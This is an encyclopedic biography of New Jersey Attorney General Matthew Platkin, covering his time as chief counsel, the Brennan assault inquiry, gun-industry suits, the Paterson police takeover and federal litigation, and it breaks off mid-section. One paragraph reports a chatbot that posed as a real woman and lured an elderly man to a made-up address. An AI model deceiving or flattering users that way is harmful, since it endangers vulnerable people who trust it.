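# Matthew Platkin's career: from Governor Murphy's chief counsel to New Jersey Attorney General

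## Education, law practice and the governor's office, 2009 to 2021

Matthew J. Platkin is an American lawyer and Democrat who was Attorney General of New Jersey, the state's chief law enforcement officer, from February 2022 to January 2026. He was chief counsel to Governor Phil Murphy from January 2018 to October 2020, and Murphy later nominated him for attorney general.

### The office of attorney general

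Most American states elect their attorney general, but under New Jersey's constitution, as it appears in FindLaw's *New Jersey Constitution of 1947 (Annotated) Art. V, § IV, ¶ 3*, the governor nominates and the state Senate confirms the attorney general, who serves "during the term of office of the Governor". The link to the governor's term dates from 1947. A 1944 law, still printed in Justia's *2013 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2013), had set a five-year term. Governors then served three years, so a new governor could easily inherit a predecessor's attorney general.

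The fixed term also gives the attorney general some protection from the governor, who can replace almost everyone else in the cabinet at any time without cause. *Having an Elected Attorney General in NJ is Not a Good Idea* (2014), by the New Jersey law firm Wilentz, argues that this exception is the one feature the system particularly needs, because the governor has no power to fire an attorney general once the Senate has confirmed that person. The usual reading is a little weaker, since a governor can still remove an attorney general for cause and the legislature can impeach one. Either way, the protection ends when the governor's term does.

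The attorney general heads the Department of Law and Public Safety, which had about 7,700 employees in early 2022, according to Platkin in Lowenstein Sandler's announcement of his nomination. The department includes the State Police; the Division of Law, whose lawyers represent state agencies in court and bring civil suits for the state; the Division on Civil Rights, which enforces the Law Against Discrimination, New Jersey's main civil rights statute; and the Division of Consumer Affairs. The attorney general also supervises the 21 county prosecutors and can take over their cases. Voters elect local prosecutors in most of the country, but in New Jersey the governor nominates them, as well as the attorney general.

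### From San Antonio to the Murphy campaign

Platkin grew up in Morris County, in northern New Jersey, and earned a bachelor's degree in political science and economics from Stanford University in 2009. He began his policy career at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. According to his National Association of Attorneys General biography, he advised members of Congress there on job growth and recovery from the 2008 financial crisis.

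Platkin got his start in campaigns in Texas. In April 2010 Rey Saldaña, a friend from his freshman dormitory, began a run for the San Antonio city council in the district where he had grown up. Platkin became his manager, though he had never managed a campaign and hardly knew the city. Both were 24 when the election was held in 2011. Platkin's newspaper opinion piece *People Don’t Vote When No One Asks Them To* (2012) recounts the campaign, focusing on which voters to contact. Local political veterans kept telling them to pull the voter rolls for the last three elections and concentrate on people who had voted in two of them. Latinos made up more than 80 percent of the district's voting-age population, but that list skewed older and whiter than the residents. Saldaña's main opponent, Leticia Cantu, was already using that list, and she had the mayor's support and more than twice the money.

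So Platkin and his campaign volunteers used online voter data to build another list, this time of young Latinos who had voted in the 2008 presidential election and never again. They contacted these voters and everyone else in their households by phone, at the door and through Facebook, and registered hundreds of new voters. They still approached regular voters in the usual way, and Saldaña himself knocked on more than 3,000 doors over six months.

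Turnout in the district rose 11 percent, about one voter in eight was voting in a city election for the first time, and Saldaña beat Cantu by 13 points, enough to avoid a runoff. These figures come from the campaign's own manager, and a single race cannot show how much of the result came from the method and how much from the appeal of a candidate from the neighborhood. The best evidence for the method is that no other San Antonio district saw its turnout rise that year.

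Stanford Law School's *Matt Platkin*, an alumni magazine profile, repeats the turnout and margin figures and places the opinion piece in his first semester of law school, but the piece dates from September 2012, the start of his second year. At Stanford he was president of the American Constitution Society, a liberal lawyers' group, and an editor of the *Stanford Law Review*. He and a classmate also pressed the school to get more students into unpaid public-interest work. In 2013 he entered New Jersey politics by joining the policy team of Cory Booker's first campaign for the U.S. Senate. He received his law degree in 2014.

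Platkin then went into private practice at Debevoise & Plimpton in New York. He worked on companies' internal investigations and on civil and criminal matters before federal prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice and New York's financial regulator. Gun violence already concerned him. In June 2015, days after a white supremacist shot and killed nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, he flew there, telling only his wife, and spent a day standing outside the church.

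In 2016 Platkin began working for Murphy, first at New Way for New Jersey, the nonprofit that Murphy ran before declaring for governor. Political observers at that point ranked Murphy third in a field of three, according to Wildstein (2020) in *Platkin to depart as Murphy’ chief counsel*. Platkin was policy director of the 2017 campaign and became chief counsel at 31, when Murphy took office in January 2018.

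### What the chief counsel did

The chief counsel and the attorney general are both senior state government lawyers, and their work overlaps. The chief counsel's client is the governor. The counsel's office reviews bills before the governor signs or vetoes them, as well as executive orders, regulations and candidates for judge and prosecutor. When somebody sues the governor, lawyers from the attorney general's department usually handle the case in court, and the chief counsel coordinates with them on the governor's behalf.

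As Murphy's chief counsel, Platkin ran a staff of more than 20 lawyers. He held the job for almost three years, by Wildstein's account the longest run since Cary Edwards served all of Governor Tom Kean's first term, from 1982 to 1986. He negotiated three annual budgets of roughly $40 billion each, managed labor negotiations, and drafted an executive order setting a target for offshore wind power. He also oversaw the nomination or renomination of three state Supreme Court justices and many lower-court judges.

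Platkin's contribution to any particular law is harder to determine. In the announcement of his departure, published by Insider NJ as *Murphy Announces Departure of Chief Counsel Matt Platkin*, Murphy credited him with advising on every consequential decision of the previous five years and named two results, the increase in the minimum wage to $15 an hour and an equal pay law. Platkin himself listed gun safety, guaranteed paid sick leave and criminal justice reform. Farewell statements are generous, and legislators sponsored and passed all of these bills. Still, Platkin had run policy for the campaign before he ran the governor's legal review, so he had an unusual chance to help turn a campaign promise into law.

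The COVID-19 pandemic made the counsel's office much more visible. Murphy declared a public health emergency on March 9, 2020, and within two weeks had ordered residents to stay at home and nonessential shops to close. He acted mainly through executive orders, and Platkin managed the drafting of more than 80 of them, according to Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm Platkin joined afterwards. Platkin also oversaw new work rules for 65,000 state employees and answered legal questions at more than 100 of the governor's televised briefings.

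### Borrowing $9.9 billion without a vote

Business closures had cut the state's tax revenue that year, and the New Jersey constitution requires a balanced budget, so Murphy wanted to borrow to cover the shortfall. The borrowing measure went from draft to final judgment in about four months.

The obstacle was the constitution's Debt Limitation Clause, which requires voter approval if the state's debts exceed one percent of the year's budget. The budget then in force appropriated $38.7 billion in state funds, so the limit was about $387 million. Murphy eventually sought more than 25 times that. But the clause has an exception for debt taken on "to meet an emergency caused by disaster". The framers added those words in 1947, with the Great Depression in mind, and no court had interpreted them.

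In April, Murphy's emergency-borrowing plan was a draft bill that left the amount blank. MyVeronaNJ's *Can Murphy’s Emergency-Borrowing Plan Survive Constitutional Challenge?* (2020) took an estimate of at least $5 billion from a bond disclosure the administration had filed. Assembly Speaker Craig Coughlin was willing to work with Murphy, but Senate President Steve Sweeney, also a Democrat, had not endorsed the plan.

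On May 7 the legislature's nonpartisan lawyers, the Office of Legislative Services, supported only part of the plan. They had no doubt that the pandemic was a disaster, and wrote that the state could borrow to pay for ventilators and protective equipment and to replace money it had expected for the current budget year but never received. It could not borrow to cover a shortfall in the next year's budget, they wrote, because by then the shortfall would be expected. Two weeks later the state treasurer estimated the shortfalls at $2.7 billion for the current year and $7.2 billion for the next, which meant that most of the borrowing Murphy needed was unconstitutional on the lawyers' reading.

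The administration went ahead anyway. The Assembly passed a bill 51 to 28 on party lines, as WHYY's *Coronavirus update* reported, and Republicans promised within minutes to sue. Sweeney eventually agreed in July to a deal that capped borrowing at $9.9 billion. Under the final text, the governor's side had to send each proposed bond issue to a commission of two senators and two Assembly members. Three of the four had to approve it within six days, and no response counted as a rejection. The bonds could run for up to 35 years, and the state pledged its sales tax to repay them.

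Murphy signed the New Jersey COVID-19 Emergency Bond Act on July 16. "We simply can't cut our way out of this," he said at the next day's briefing (New Jersey Office of the Governor, *TRANSCRIPT*, 2020). The Republican State Committee had already sued, and that day the state Supreme Court took the case, skipping the lower courts, because the budget year would end on September 30.

The challengers made two main arguments. First, they cited *Lance v. McGreevey*, a 2004 case in which the court held that the state may not count the proceeds of a certain kind of bond as revenue when it balances the budget. They argued that even if the emergency exception let the state borrow, it did not loosen the separate requirement of a balanced budget. Second, they argued, much as the legislative lawyers had in May, that a foreseeable fall in tax receipts is not an emergency. The state answered that the framers,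 who had lived through the Depression, wanted the government to have flexible tools for exactly this kind of collapse.

Some of the justices seemed uneasy at the argument on August 5. Chief Justice Stuart Rabner asked whether the state could spend $1 billion of the money on a sports arena. NJBIZ reported that Justice Lee Solomon asked whether putting $9 billion into the general fund and reviewing the spending afterwards was exactly what the debt limit was meant to prevent.

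A week later the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act. Rabner's opinion in *New Jersey Republican State Committee v. Philip D. Murphy* (2020) rejected the foreseeability argument because the constitution does not distinguish between foreseen and unforeseen emergencies, and a continuing emergency is still an emergency even if people expect it to continue. The emergency included the damage to the state's finances, so the state could borrow to keep schools, police and prisons running as well as to buy masks. The challengers' reading of the balanced budget requirement would have let the state borrow in a disaster but not spend the money. The court thought that absurd and left *Lance* in force for ordinary times.

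Solomon's worry did affect the result. Because the act tied the borrowing to the revenue shortfall and named no particular programs, the court held that the state could borrow no more than the actual shortfall, and it required the governor or the treasurer to certify the current figure publicly before each round of borrowing. Rabner added that the arena would not qualify. The limit had an immediate effect because the treasurer's estimate of the shortfall had fallen to $9.2 billion by the end of July. The state could not have borrowed the last $700 million that the legislature had authorized unless the forecast worsened again.

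Platkin's office reviewed all legislation that came before the governor, including this act, but he did not argue the case. Jean Reilly, an assistant attorney general, argued it for the state. The opinion lists her and five other lawyers from the attorney general's department, under Attorney General Gurbir Grewal, but does not list Platkin.

The division of labor matters for a claim Platkin's law firm has made about his litigation record. When Lowenstein Sandler announced his hiring in 2020, it wrote that he had contributed to more than two dozen pandemic lawsuits "without losing a single matter". When it announced his nomination in 2022, it credited him with managing all of the state's pandemic litigation, still without a loss. The second claim is considerably broader, and both come from a firm with an interest in its partner's reputation.

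The bond case fits the claim if a ruling that upholds a law and tightens it counts as a win, which for practical purposes it surely does. *Robinson v. Murphy*, a challenge by a priest and a rabbi to the state's limits on worship, fits less well. New Jersey won the first round in federal court, but in December 2020, two months after Platkin left, the U.S. Supreme Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back for reconsideration. Although this was not a final defeat and came after his time in office, it makes the unqualified 2022 version of the claim hard to accept. The 2020 version, about cases decided while he was in office, may well be true, but one favorable judgment out of more than two dozen lawsuits cannot establish it.

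### Washington and Lowenstein Sandler

Platkin had briefly left the governor's staff less than two months before the emergency began. On January 14, 2020, he filed a letter of resignation, attended Murphy's annual address to the legislature and drove to Washington to advise Booker, by then a senator, on the first impeachment trial of President Donald Trump. Wildstein (2020), in *Platkin resigns; Garrenger named acting chief counsel*, reported that Robert Garrenger, a career state employee who had worked for governors of both parties, became acting chief counsel and ran the office with three deputies. Everyone expected Platkin to return, and he did after 20 days. His later biographies call the absence a leave, which is more accurate than calling it a resignation.

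Murphy announced Platkin's final departure on September 16, 2020, and Platkin left in mid-October, once the state had a new budget. Lowenstein Sandler, a national firm long established in New Jersey, made him a partner in its white-collar criminal defense and business litigation groups. Other top state officials had also joined the firm, including Christopher Porrino, the head of its litigation department, who had been both chief counsel and attorney general under Murphy's Republican predecessor, Chris Christie.

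Munoz, reporting the move for the business paper NJBIZ, noted that Murphy's administration had recently hired Lowenstein to represent it in the controversy over Katie Brennan's sexual assault complaint, and that the firm had represented a nursing home in Andover where more than a dozen residents died in a COVID-19 outbreak that April. Munoz did not allege any impropriety in the hiring. Platkin stayed at the firm for about sixteen months, representing companies and individuals and sitting on its pro bono committee, until Murphy asked him back in February 2022.

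## The Brennan inquiry and the contested confirmation, 2018 to 2022

The controversy for which Murphy's administration hired Lowenstein Sandler began with an allegation by Katie Brennan, a state housing official who had volunteered on the 2017 campaign. She said that a campaign colleague, Albert Alvarez, sexually assaulted her in the early hours of April 8, 2017. Alvarez denied it and called the encounter consensual. CBS New York's *Murphy Administration 'Seriously Mishandled' Staffer's Sexual Assault Allegation* quotes his statement, "I have been falsely accused." Two county prosecutors' offices brought no charges, and the legislative committee that examined the administration's response made no finding on whether an assault happened.

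The committee asked about what happened afterwards. Alvarez got a senior state job in January 2018, when several of Murphy's aides already knew that someone had accused him, and kept it until October. Platkin learned of the accusation in March and did not tell the governor. That decision was still an issue four years later, when the state Senate considered Platkin for attorney general.

The Select Oversight Committee, a joint legislative committee, held nine days of hearings and heard fourteen fact witnesses. On June 5, 2019, it voted to release its 123-page report, according to Fox 29's *Panel finds Murphy staff mishandled assault claim response* (2019). By then the administration had received its own review, commissioned in October 2018, the day after the *Wall Street Journal* published Brennan's account. Verniero, Carucci and Lyons interviewed Murphy and his senior aides for this review,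 *Report on the Vetting and Hiring Practices of the Governor-elect’s Transition Office* (2019). Peter Verniero, the lead author, was a former state Supreme Court justice. Brennan and Alvarez declined interviews, so the review drew on Brennan's testimony to the committee.

Verniero's review deserves some suspicion because the governor ordered it into his own office. But the two inquiries mostly agree on what happened in 2018, and Verniero also found against Platkin on the main legal question.

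### Who hired Alvarez

In December 2017, Brennan's friend Justin Braz told three people in Murphy's transition office about her accusation without naming her. They were the transition's lawyer, executive director Jose Lozano and incoming chief of staff Pete Cammarano. Platkin was not among them. The three considered an investigation but decided against it, partly because they did not know who the accuser was, and none of them asked Alvarez about the accusation. In January, Alvarez became chief of staff at the Schools Development Authority, at $140,000 a year.

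Every Murphy official who testified denied having hired him or knowing who had. Lozano said he had assumed that either Cammarano or Platkin, as incoming chief counsel, approved the hire. Platkin denied any involvement, and neither Verniero and colleagues nor the committee found evidence of any. The committee concluded that Cammarano made the decision and Lozano carried it out (Biryukov, 2019, *Select Committee report questions honesty of some Murphy officials*).

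The committee was less willing to believe Platkin about what he knew, and wrote that his claim to have had no direct knowledge of the hiring "strained credulity". Alvarez had testified that either Cammarano or Platkin would have had to sign off, but he could not say who did, so he was describing how he expected such an office to work. Neither inquiry gathered evidence that disproved Platkin's denial of a role in the hiring.

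### From the dinner to the resignation

Brennan testified that over dinner on March 20, 2018, she told Platkin about the assault. Platkin recalled the date as March 21. On March 22 he reported it to Heather Taylor, the chief ethics officer in the governor's office, and asked her to refer it to the attorney general's office, a designated contact for harassment complaints from the governor's staff. He also told Cammarano that day. The two men decided that Alvarez should leave state government.

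Cammarano met Alvarez on March 26 and urged him to look for other work. Alvarez denied any wrongdoing. Cammarano believed afterward that Alvarez "fully understood" he should resign, but Alvarez later testified that nobody told him to leave until June. The committee complained that a written record would have settled this and several other disputes.

Melissa Liebermann, the attorney general's chief of staff, responded to the referral the next day. She advised that the state's equal employment rules provided no way to investigate, because neither Brennan nor Alvarez had been a state employee at the time and the alleged assault did not happen on state property. Her office added that the state could not pay outside lawyers to investigate, and suggested that the Murphy campaign committee might. Taylor gave Brennan the answer four weeks later, on April 24.

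Platkin told Verniero and colleagues that this conclusion disappointed him. Liebermann had considered when and where the alleged assault took place, and they thought the conclusion was a reasonable reading of the rules. Their one reservation was that the state might have had discretion to look into the accusation if anyone had asked whether Alvarez might be a risk to the people he now worked with. No part of the executive branch ever investigated the accusation as a workplace matter.

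Alvarez stayed in his job, and on June 1 Brennan emailed Murphy to ask for a meeting about "something that happened during the campaign". She gave no details. Murphy replied within the hour with "Hang in" and "We are on it", and forwarded the message to his campaign lawyer, Jonathan Berkon, with a copy to Platkin. Murphy told Verniero's team that he thought it was a campaign matter and that he used those phrases whenever he passed something on to his staff. Platkin then told Berkon what the accusation was, and they agreed that Berkon should call Brennan.

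Platkin also went back to the question of Alvarez's job. On June 6 he met Charles McKenna, who ran the schools authority, and told him to speak to Alvarez about leaving government, but did not say why. McKenna did so the next day and told Alvarez he could call Platkin with any questions. Platkin and Alvarez spoke later that day, and Platkin texted McKenna that Alvarez "will look for other employment".

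Nearly four more months went by. The authority needed a replacement, and the administration was willing to let Alvarez find another job first. In August a new pay regulation raised his salary to $170,000. McKenna left the same month, and nobody told his successor, Lizette Delgado-Polanco, about the accusation. By September, Platkin knew that Alvarez had a firm deadline of October 31 to leave. Alvarez resigned on October 2, when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter began asking questions. Murphy said he first heard of the accusation that day, and Verniero's team found nothing to contradict him.

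Verniero and colleagues concluded that the governor's office should have followed up faster after March. They linked the firmer message in June to Brennan's continued efforts to be heard. Murphy accepted the criticism. In a statement carried in New Jersey 101.5's *Murphy wishes he had known sooner about rape accusation*, he said his staff should have acted "more swiftly and decisively" once they had decided to remove Alvarez.

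### Could Platkin have told the governor?

Platkin defended his silence before the committee on January 18, 2019. He testified that he had believed the equal employment rules required him to keep the complaint confidential, even from Murphy. His concern had some basis, since a state employee who breaks those rules can lose his job.

The confidentiality rule applies only "to the extent practical and appropriate under the circumstances". It covers "the investigative process", and by March 27 there was no investigation to protect. Platkin answered, in WHYY's *Murphy chief counsel says he followed rules in keeping rape allegation from governor*, that a complaint from a state employee stays protected even when the rules do not allow an investigation. Lawmakers also pointed out that the policy allows disclosure to officials with a "legitimate need to know" (Associated Press, 2019).

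Platkin's own conduct further weakened the argument. He had told Cammarano in March and Berkon, a campaign lawyer who did not work for the state, in June. It is hard to see why Berkon would need to know but the governor would not. Other officials testified that Platkin had told them to keep the matter secret as well.

The committee called Platkin's reading of the rules erroneous. Verniero and colleagues were gentler, finding "sufficient leeway" in the rules for a governor to hear of accusations against a senior official, and they recommended better training. Platkin conceded to the committee that, with hindsight, it would be fair to reach a different conclusion about who should have known, but said he had used his judgment as he understood the policy at the time. The evidence fits an overcautious legal reading. It does not rule out the possibility that keeping the governor uninformed was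 also convenient, though neither inquiry found proof of that.

### Recusal

The committee also said that Platkin should have formally recused himself. He was a friend of Brennan's and, according to Verniero and colleagues, had apparently supported her hiring for her state job. He had told Verniero's team that he and Alvarez were "definitely professional friends", but told the committee that they were not really friends. He had also attended the campaign gathering that preceded the alleged assault, which made him a possible witness.

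Platkin said he had not formally recused himself because Taylor understood his potential conflicts. The committee wrote that Taylor's testimony appeared to contradict this, and neither of them testified that he had told her about attending the gathering. The committee suspected that these ties led him to manage the matter "from the shadows" and avoid direct contact with Brennan and Alvarez as much as he could.

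The record only partly supports that last charge. Platkin left it to Berkon to call Brennan in June, and to McKenna to have the first conversation with Alvarez that month, but he spoke to Alvarez himself on June 7 and again in September. Those conversations arguably strengthen the case for recusal, because they show that he was still helping to decide how and when Alvarez would leave. The administration's review did not address recusal, which was outside its terms.

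The committee found that Platkin had reported the complaint promptly. He told the people responsible for handling it within two days of the dinner. His actions in March were largely sound, apart from the decision not to tell Murphy. His record is weaker over the next six months, when he knew that Alvarez was still in his job and that nobody was investigating.

### Reactions and the settlement

Verniero's team had concluded that "the system failed". Loretta Weinberg, the Senate majority leader and co-chair of the committee, rejected that wording when the committee's report came out, although she was a Democrat like Murphy. She said the people who made up the system had failed Brennan. Brennan (2019) said in *Brennan On Oversight Committee Report* that she had raised the alarm at every stage and had not been heard.

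The committee made no criminal referrals, Biryukov (2019) reported in *Select committee won’t make any criminal referrals*. Its two Republican senators abstained from the vote on the report. Corrado and Oroho (2019) explained in *Senate Minority Statement on the Report of the New Jersey Legislative Select Oversight Committee* that they did not disagree with the report's general content but thought the committee's work was incomplete.

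Brennan had also sued Alvarez, the state and the Murphy campaign. They settled for $1 million on May 15, 2020, while Platkin was still chief counsel. The terms appear in the New Jersey Governor's Office's *State of New Jersey, Murphy for Governor, Katie Brennan, and Albert Alvarez* (2020). A charity of Brennan's choice for sexual assault survivors received $600,000, and her lawyers received $400,000. The state paid $800,000 and the campaign's insurer paid the rest. Nobody admitted wrongdoing, and all sides permanently dropped their claims and counterclaims. The state also agreed to let employees who report harassment bring a support person to interviews with investigators. Platkin was not a party to the settlement, so it did not decide anything about his conduct.

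### Nomination and the Essex County hold

Murphy nominated Platkin, then 35, for attorney general on February 3, 2022. The state had gone six months without a confirmed attorney general. Platkin became acting attorney general on February 14, with the powers of the office but without the Senate's approval. NAAG counts him as the state's 62nd attorney general, while other sources count him as the 56th.

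The first obstacle to the nomination came from two senators in the governor's own party, Essex County Democrats Nia Gill and Richard Codey. They held it up using senatorial courtesy, the unwritten practice that lets senators from a nominee's home county block a nomination without a vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee did not vote until August 8, when it approved Platkin 8 to 2. The full Senate confirmed him 24 to 10 on September 29, after he had served as acting attorney general for seven and a half months.

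Opponents argued that Platkin lacked the experience for the job. He had finished law school eight years earlier and had never been a prosecutor, yet he would supervise all 21 county prosecutors and a department of thousands. His supporters could point to his years as chief counsel. That work had prepared him well for the civil side of the job, but much less for criminal cases and running the State Police, where he would have to rely on career staff.

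Platkin's closeness to Murphy was a harder objection to answer. He had worked for Murphy since 2016, except for one period at a law firm, and an attorney general sometimes has to investigate the governor's administration or tell the governor that a plan is illegal. The Brennan case was an awkward example because Platkin would now lead the office that had received her complaint in 2018. A similar complaint from the governor's staff could end up with their recent colleague.

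The best reply to critics who doubted Platkin's independence is that confirmation brings job protection, which would make him less dependent on Murphy than he was as an acting official. The long hold on his confirmation therefore prolonged the dependence that should have worried them. Job protection leaves an attorney general free to disagree with the governor but doesn't ensure that he will, and in 2022 senators had no record by which to judge whether Platkin would. He later broke with Murphy over the design of primary ballots.

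Critics also objected to the pandemic orders whose drafting Platkin had managed, although it was Murphy who decided to issue them. On Brennan, opponents could cite the committee report's findings on confidentiality and recusal, while supporters could cite its findings that he reported the complaint promptly and that no evidence tied him to the hiring. The committee had published these findings three years earlier, so the senators were deciding how much weight to give known facts.

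Three Republicans voted to confirm him. Without them he would have had 21 votes, the smallest possible majority in the 40-seat Senate.

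## Guns, policing, technology and federal lawsuits, 2022 to 2025

When Murphy nominated him in 2022, Platkin named gun violence, civil rights, policing and mental health as his priorities. His gun and policing cases relied the most on untested law. In his last full year, lawsuits against the second Trump administration also became a large part of the job.

### Suing gun businesses

In 2022, after mass shootings at a supermarket in Buffalo and an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, New Jersey passed a law that lets the attorney general sue gun makers and sellers. A business can be liable if it knowingly or recklessly contributes to a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public, or if it fails to adopt "reasonable controls", such as checks that keep ammunition from people barred from owning guns.

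Since 2005, the federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act has barred many lawsuits that blame gun companies for crimes other people commit with their products. It makes an exception for a company that knowingly broke a state or federal law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation caused the harm. New Jersey had to work around the federal restriction, and its 2022 statute did so by giving the state such a law to enforce.

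Platkin created the Statewide Affirmative Firearms Enforcement (SAFE) Office that July to bring the suits. It had six staff in late 2025 and received its own appropriation of $450,000 a year starting in the 2024 budget year. The Joyce Foundation's *The NJ SAFE Office* (2026), a favorable study based largely on interviews with the office, credits SAFE with more civil suits against the gun industry in three years than any state attorney general had ever brought. That record was not hard to set, since only eight attorneys general sued gun businesses between 2005 and 2025.

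In December 2023, SAFE filed one of its first suits, against FSS Armory, a gun shop in Morris County. According to the state's complaint, the shop kept stacks of guns within reach of a ground-floor window, and pictures on its website showed them there. In January 2023 a group of burglars searched for gun stores on a phone, found FSS, broke two panes of glass and took 18 guns. Within hours they used the guns to rob a jewelry store. Police later recovered nine of the 18, all in connection with crimes. FSS settled in July 2025, agreeing to lock up its stock at night, put bars on the windows, accept an independent inspection every six months for four years and pay the state $125,000.

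The FSS case relied partly on older storage rules and ordinary negligence. To test the "reasonable controls" requirement, SAFE sent undercover investigators to gun shops in spring 2024. Point Blank Guns and Ammo sold them 1,000 rounds of rifle ammunition and a pistol magazine for cash without asking for identification. The shop settled in March 2025 and agreed to check permits and keep sales records for three years. Butch's Gun World, which SAFE sued over similar sales, fought the case and lost that July. The judge found no evidence that the store had "established any controls", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

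SAFE's best-known opponent is Glock. In December 2024, Platkin and Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, each sued the company in his own state's courts over "Glock switches". These small parts sell on the street for less than $20 and turn a Glock pistol into a machine gun that fires about 1,200 rounds a minute. New Jersey alleges that Glock has known since at least 1988 how easily its pistols can be converted this way.

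Glock argued that the 2005 federal act bars the suit. According to Bearing Arms' *Judge Allows New Jersey's Lawsuit Against Major Gun Maker to Continue* (2025), Glock also argued that the state law violates the First and Second Amendments and is so vague about what counts as "reasonable" that manufacturers cannot tell what it prohibits. In October 2025, Judge Lisa Adubato refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether Glock is liable.

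A month later Glock announced that it would discontinue two pistol lines and replace them with a design meant to resist switches. The Joyce Foundation attributes this to the states' lawsuits, and the timing suggests that they mattered. But Maryland, Chicago, Baltimore and Seattle had also sued, so New Jersey can claim only part of the credit. It was too early to know whether the new design would resist future switches.

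The 2022 law is still under challenge. A federal court dismissed the first suit by NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, because the state had not yet enforced the law against any of its members. When NSSF sued again, a judge declined to rule because the state was by then enforcing the law against a member. Together, the two decisions left NSSF very little time to sue. The Third Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, revived the second case in September 2026, according to the NSSF statement in The Shooting Wire's *Third Circuit Allows NSSF Challenge to N.J.'s 'Reasonable Controls' Law* (2026).

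Shootings fell steeply while Platkin was in office. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Year in Review 2025* reports that 1,413 people were shot in 2021 and fewer than 1,000 in 2023, the first year below 1,000 since the state began counting in 2009. The 2025 total was 28 percent below the 2024 total and more than 60 percent below the level at the start of 2022, which would put it under 570.

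Platkin attributed the decline to a combination of policing, violence intervention programs, strict gun laws and SAFE. How much each contributed is hard to say. Shootings also fell nationally over these years from a pandemic-era peak, so almost any state would show an improvement over 2021. SAFE can have contributed little to the early part of the decline, because it filed its first suits in December 2023, when that record-low year was nearly over.

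### The Paterson police takeover

In March 2023, Paterson police shot and killed Najee Seabrooks, an anti-violence worker who was having a mental health crisis, after an hours-long standoff. Later that month, Platkin took control of the city's police department. He cited longstanding problems with oversight and public trust, and reassigned the police chief, Engelbert Ribeiro, to a state training commission in Trenton.

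New Jersey lawyers call such a takeover supersession. An attorney general can clearly take over a county prosecutor's case, but his power to run a city's police force against the city's wishes was much less clear. Paterson challenged the takeover in court, and on December 18, 2024, an appeals court ruled that Platkin lacked that power. It ordered him to return control of the department and send Ribeiro back to the city. Mayor Andre Sayegh welcomed the decision as a victory for local government, according to CBS News' *Paterson Police Department back under local control after ruling*. Platkin said he was deeply disappointed and would appeal. The state Supreme Court paused the ruling the next day, so the officer Platkin had appointed stayed in charge.

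Civil rights groups supported Platkin. The ACLU of New Jersey argued that supersession was a necessary tool to stop police from abusing vulnerable people, and the League of Women Voters argued that earlier takeovers had improved troubled departments.

On July 23, 2025, the state Supreme Court unanimously upheld the takeover, which kept the department under the attorney general's control. The legislature had appropriated $18 million for the takeover and waived some training requirements for the officer who would run the department, and the justices took this as evidence that lawmakers had authorized Platkin to act in Paterson. But they declined to decide whether an attorney general has a general power to take over city police, as Bloomberg Government's *NJ Justices Uphold Top Cop's Paterson Police Takeover* (2025) reported. An attorney general who wants to take over another city's police would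 be much safer with the legislature's support.

In the first eleven months of 2025, overall crime in Paterson was 8.9 percent lower than in the same period of 2024, and the number of shooting victims fell by 48.8 percent. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General attributes part of the decline to a rise in illegal guns recovered, from 126 to 134, but eight more guns seem unlikely to explain much of it. Platkin justified the takeover by citing excessive force and lost trust, so changes inside the department are a more relevant test of it than crime totals. Paterson moved its internal affairs unit out of police headquarters, and in January 2025 it began a program that uses data and body-camera video to identify officers who need retraining before a problem gets worse.

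Platkin's main answer to cases like Seabrooks's was ARRIVE Together, a program that brings mental health professionals into police responses. It began in one county in December 2021, shortly before he took office. By 2025 it operated in all 21 counties, with $20.1 million in that year's budget, and he expected it to pass 15,000 interactions by the end of the year.

### Algorithms, social media and chatbots

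Platkin mostly applied existing law to new technology. In January 2025, he and the Division on Civil Rights issued guidance on algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment or effects resulting from automated decision tools. The guidance explains how the Law Against Discrimination applies to employers, landlords and other businesses that use these tools.

That March, in a case that involved no algorithm, the division found probable cause to believe that a Highland Park landlord had discriminated against people with federal housing vouchers by requiring every applicant to earn twice the monthly rent. The landlord would have faced the same problem if screening software had applied the cutoff.

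In April 2025, Murphy signed a separate law that made it a crime to create or share deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) for unlawful purposes. Platkin's department and the county prosecutors were responsible for enforcing it.

Platkin used the Consumer Fraud Act against social media companies. His office joined other states in suing Meta in 2023 and TikTok in 2024, and it sued the messaging app Discord in 2025. The state alleges that Discord told parents its app was safe for children while knowing that its safety features did not work as promised and that predators were using the app to find victims. Discord disputes the claims.

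In December 2025 Platkin led 42 attorneys general from both parties in a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. Mercer Times' *AG Platkin leads coalition urging tech firms to curb harmful AI chatbot* describes one of the letter's cases. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from Piscataway, believed a chatbot on Facebook Messenger was a real woman. It invited him to a made-up address in New York, and he died after falling on the way. The attorneys general asked for safety tests, a way to recall faulty products and clear warnings to users. They set a deadline of January 16, 2026, four days before Platkin left office.

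### Suing the Trump administration

Platkin's office filed dozens of lawsuits against the Trump administration in 2025, nearly always with other states. The office says the suits produced more than a dozen preliminary injunctions, favorable rulings and agreements. Many of these wins were provisional, because a preliminary injunction blocks a policy only while the case continues.

Much of the litigation was about money. The states won orders against a freeze on tens of billions of dollars in federal funds for New Jersey. They also sued when the government suspended food assistance during that fall's shutdown, a suspension that affected about 812,000 people in New Jersey. After the federal government agreed to stop enforcing its ban on forced reset triggers, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, New Jersey and 15 other states sued to keep the triggers out of their states.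 A month later the government promised not to return any of the seized triggers to those states, and the suit ended without a ruling.

The birthright citizenship case was the most prominent. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop recognizing the citizenship of children born in the United States to parents who were there illegally or temporarily. The next day, New Jersey led 18 states, the District of Columbia and San Francisco in a lawsuit arguing that the order violated the Fourteenth Amendment. A federal judge soon blocked the order nationwide.

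The administration then asked the Supreme Court to narrow the injunction. Jeremy Feigenbaum, New Jersey's solicitor general, argued for the states in May. The justices limited judges' power to block a policy for people who are not part of a lawsuit, and told the lower court to reconsider the scope of its injunction. They did not decide whether the order was constitutional. In July the states again won a nationwide injunction.

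### The First Choice subpoena

Platkin's office wanted federal judges to step in quickly in its suits against Trump, but argued that the federal courts should wait when First Choice Women's Resource Centers sued Platkin. First Choice is a religious nonprofit that opposes abortion and has five centers for pregnant women in New Jersey. It does not refer clients for abortions.

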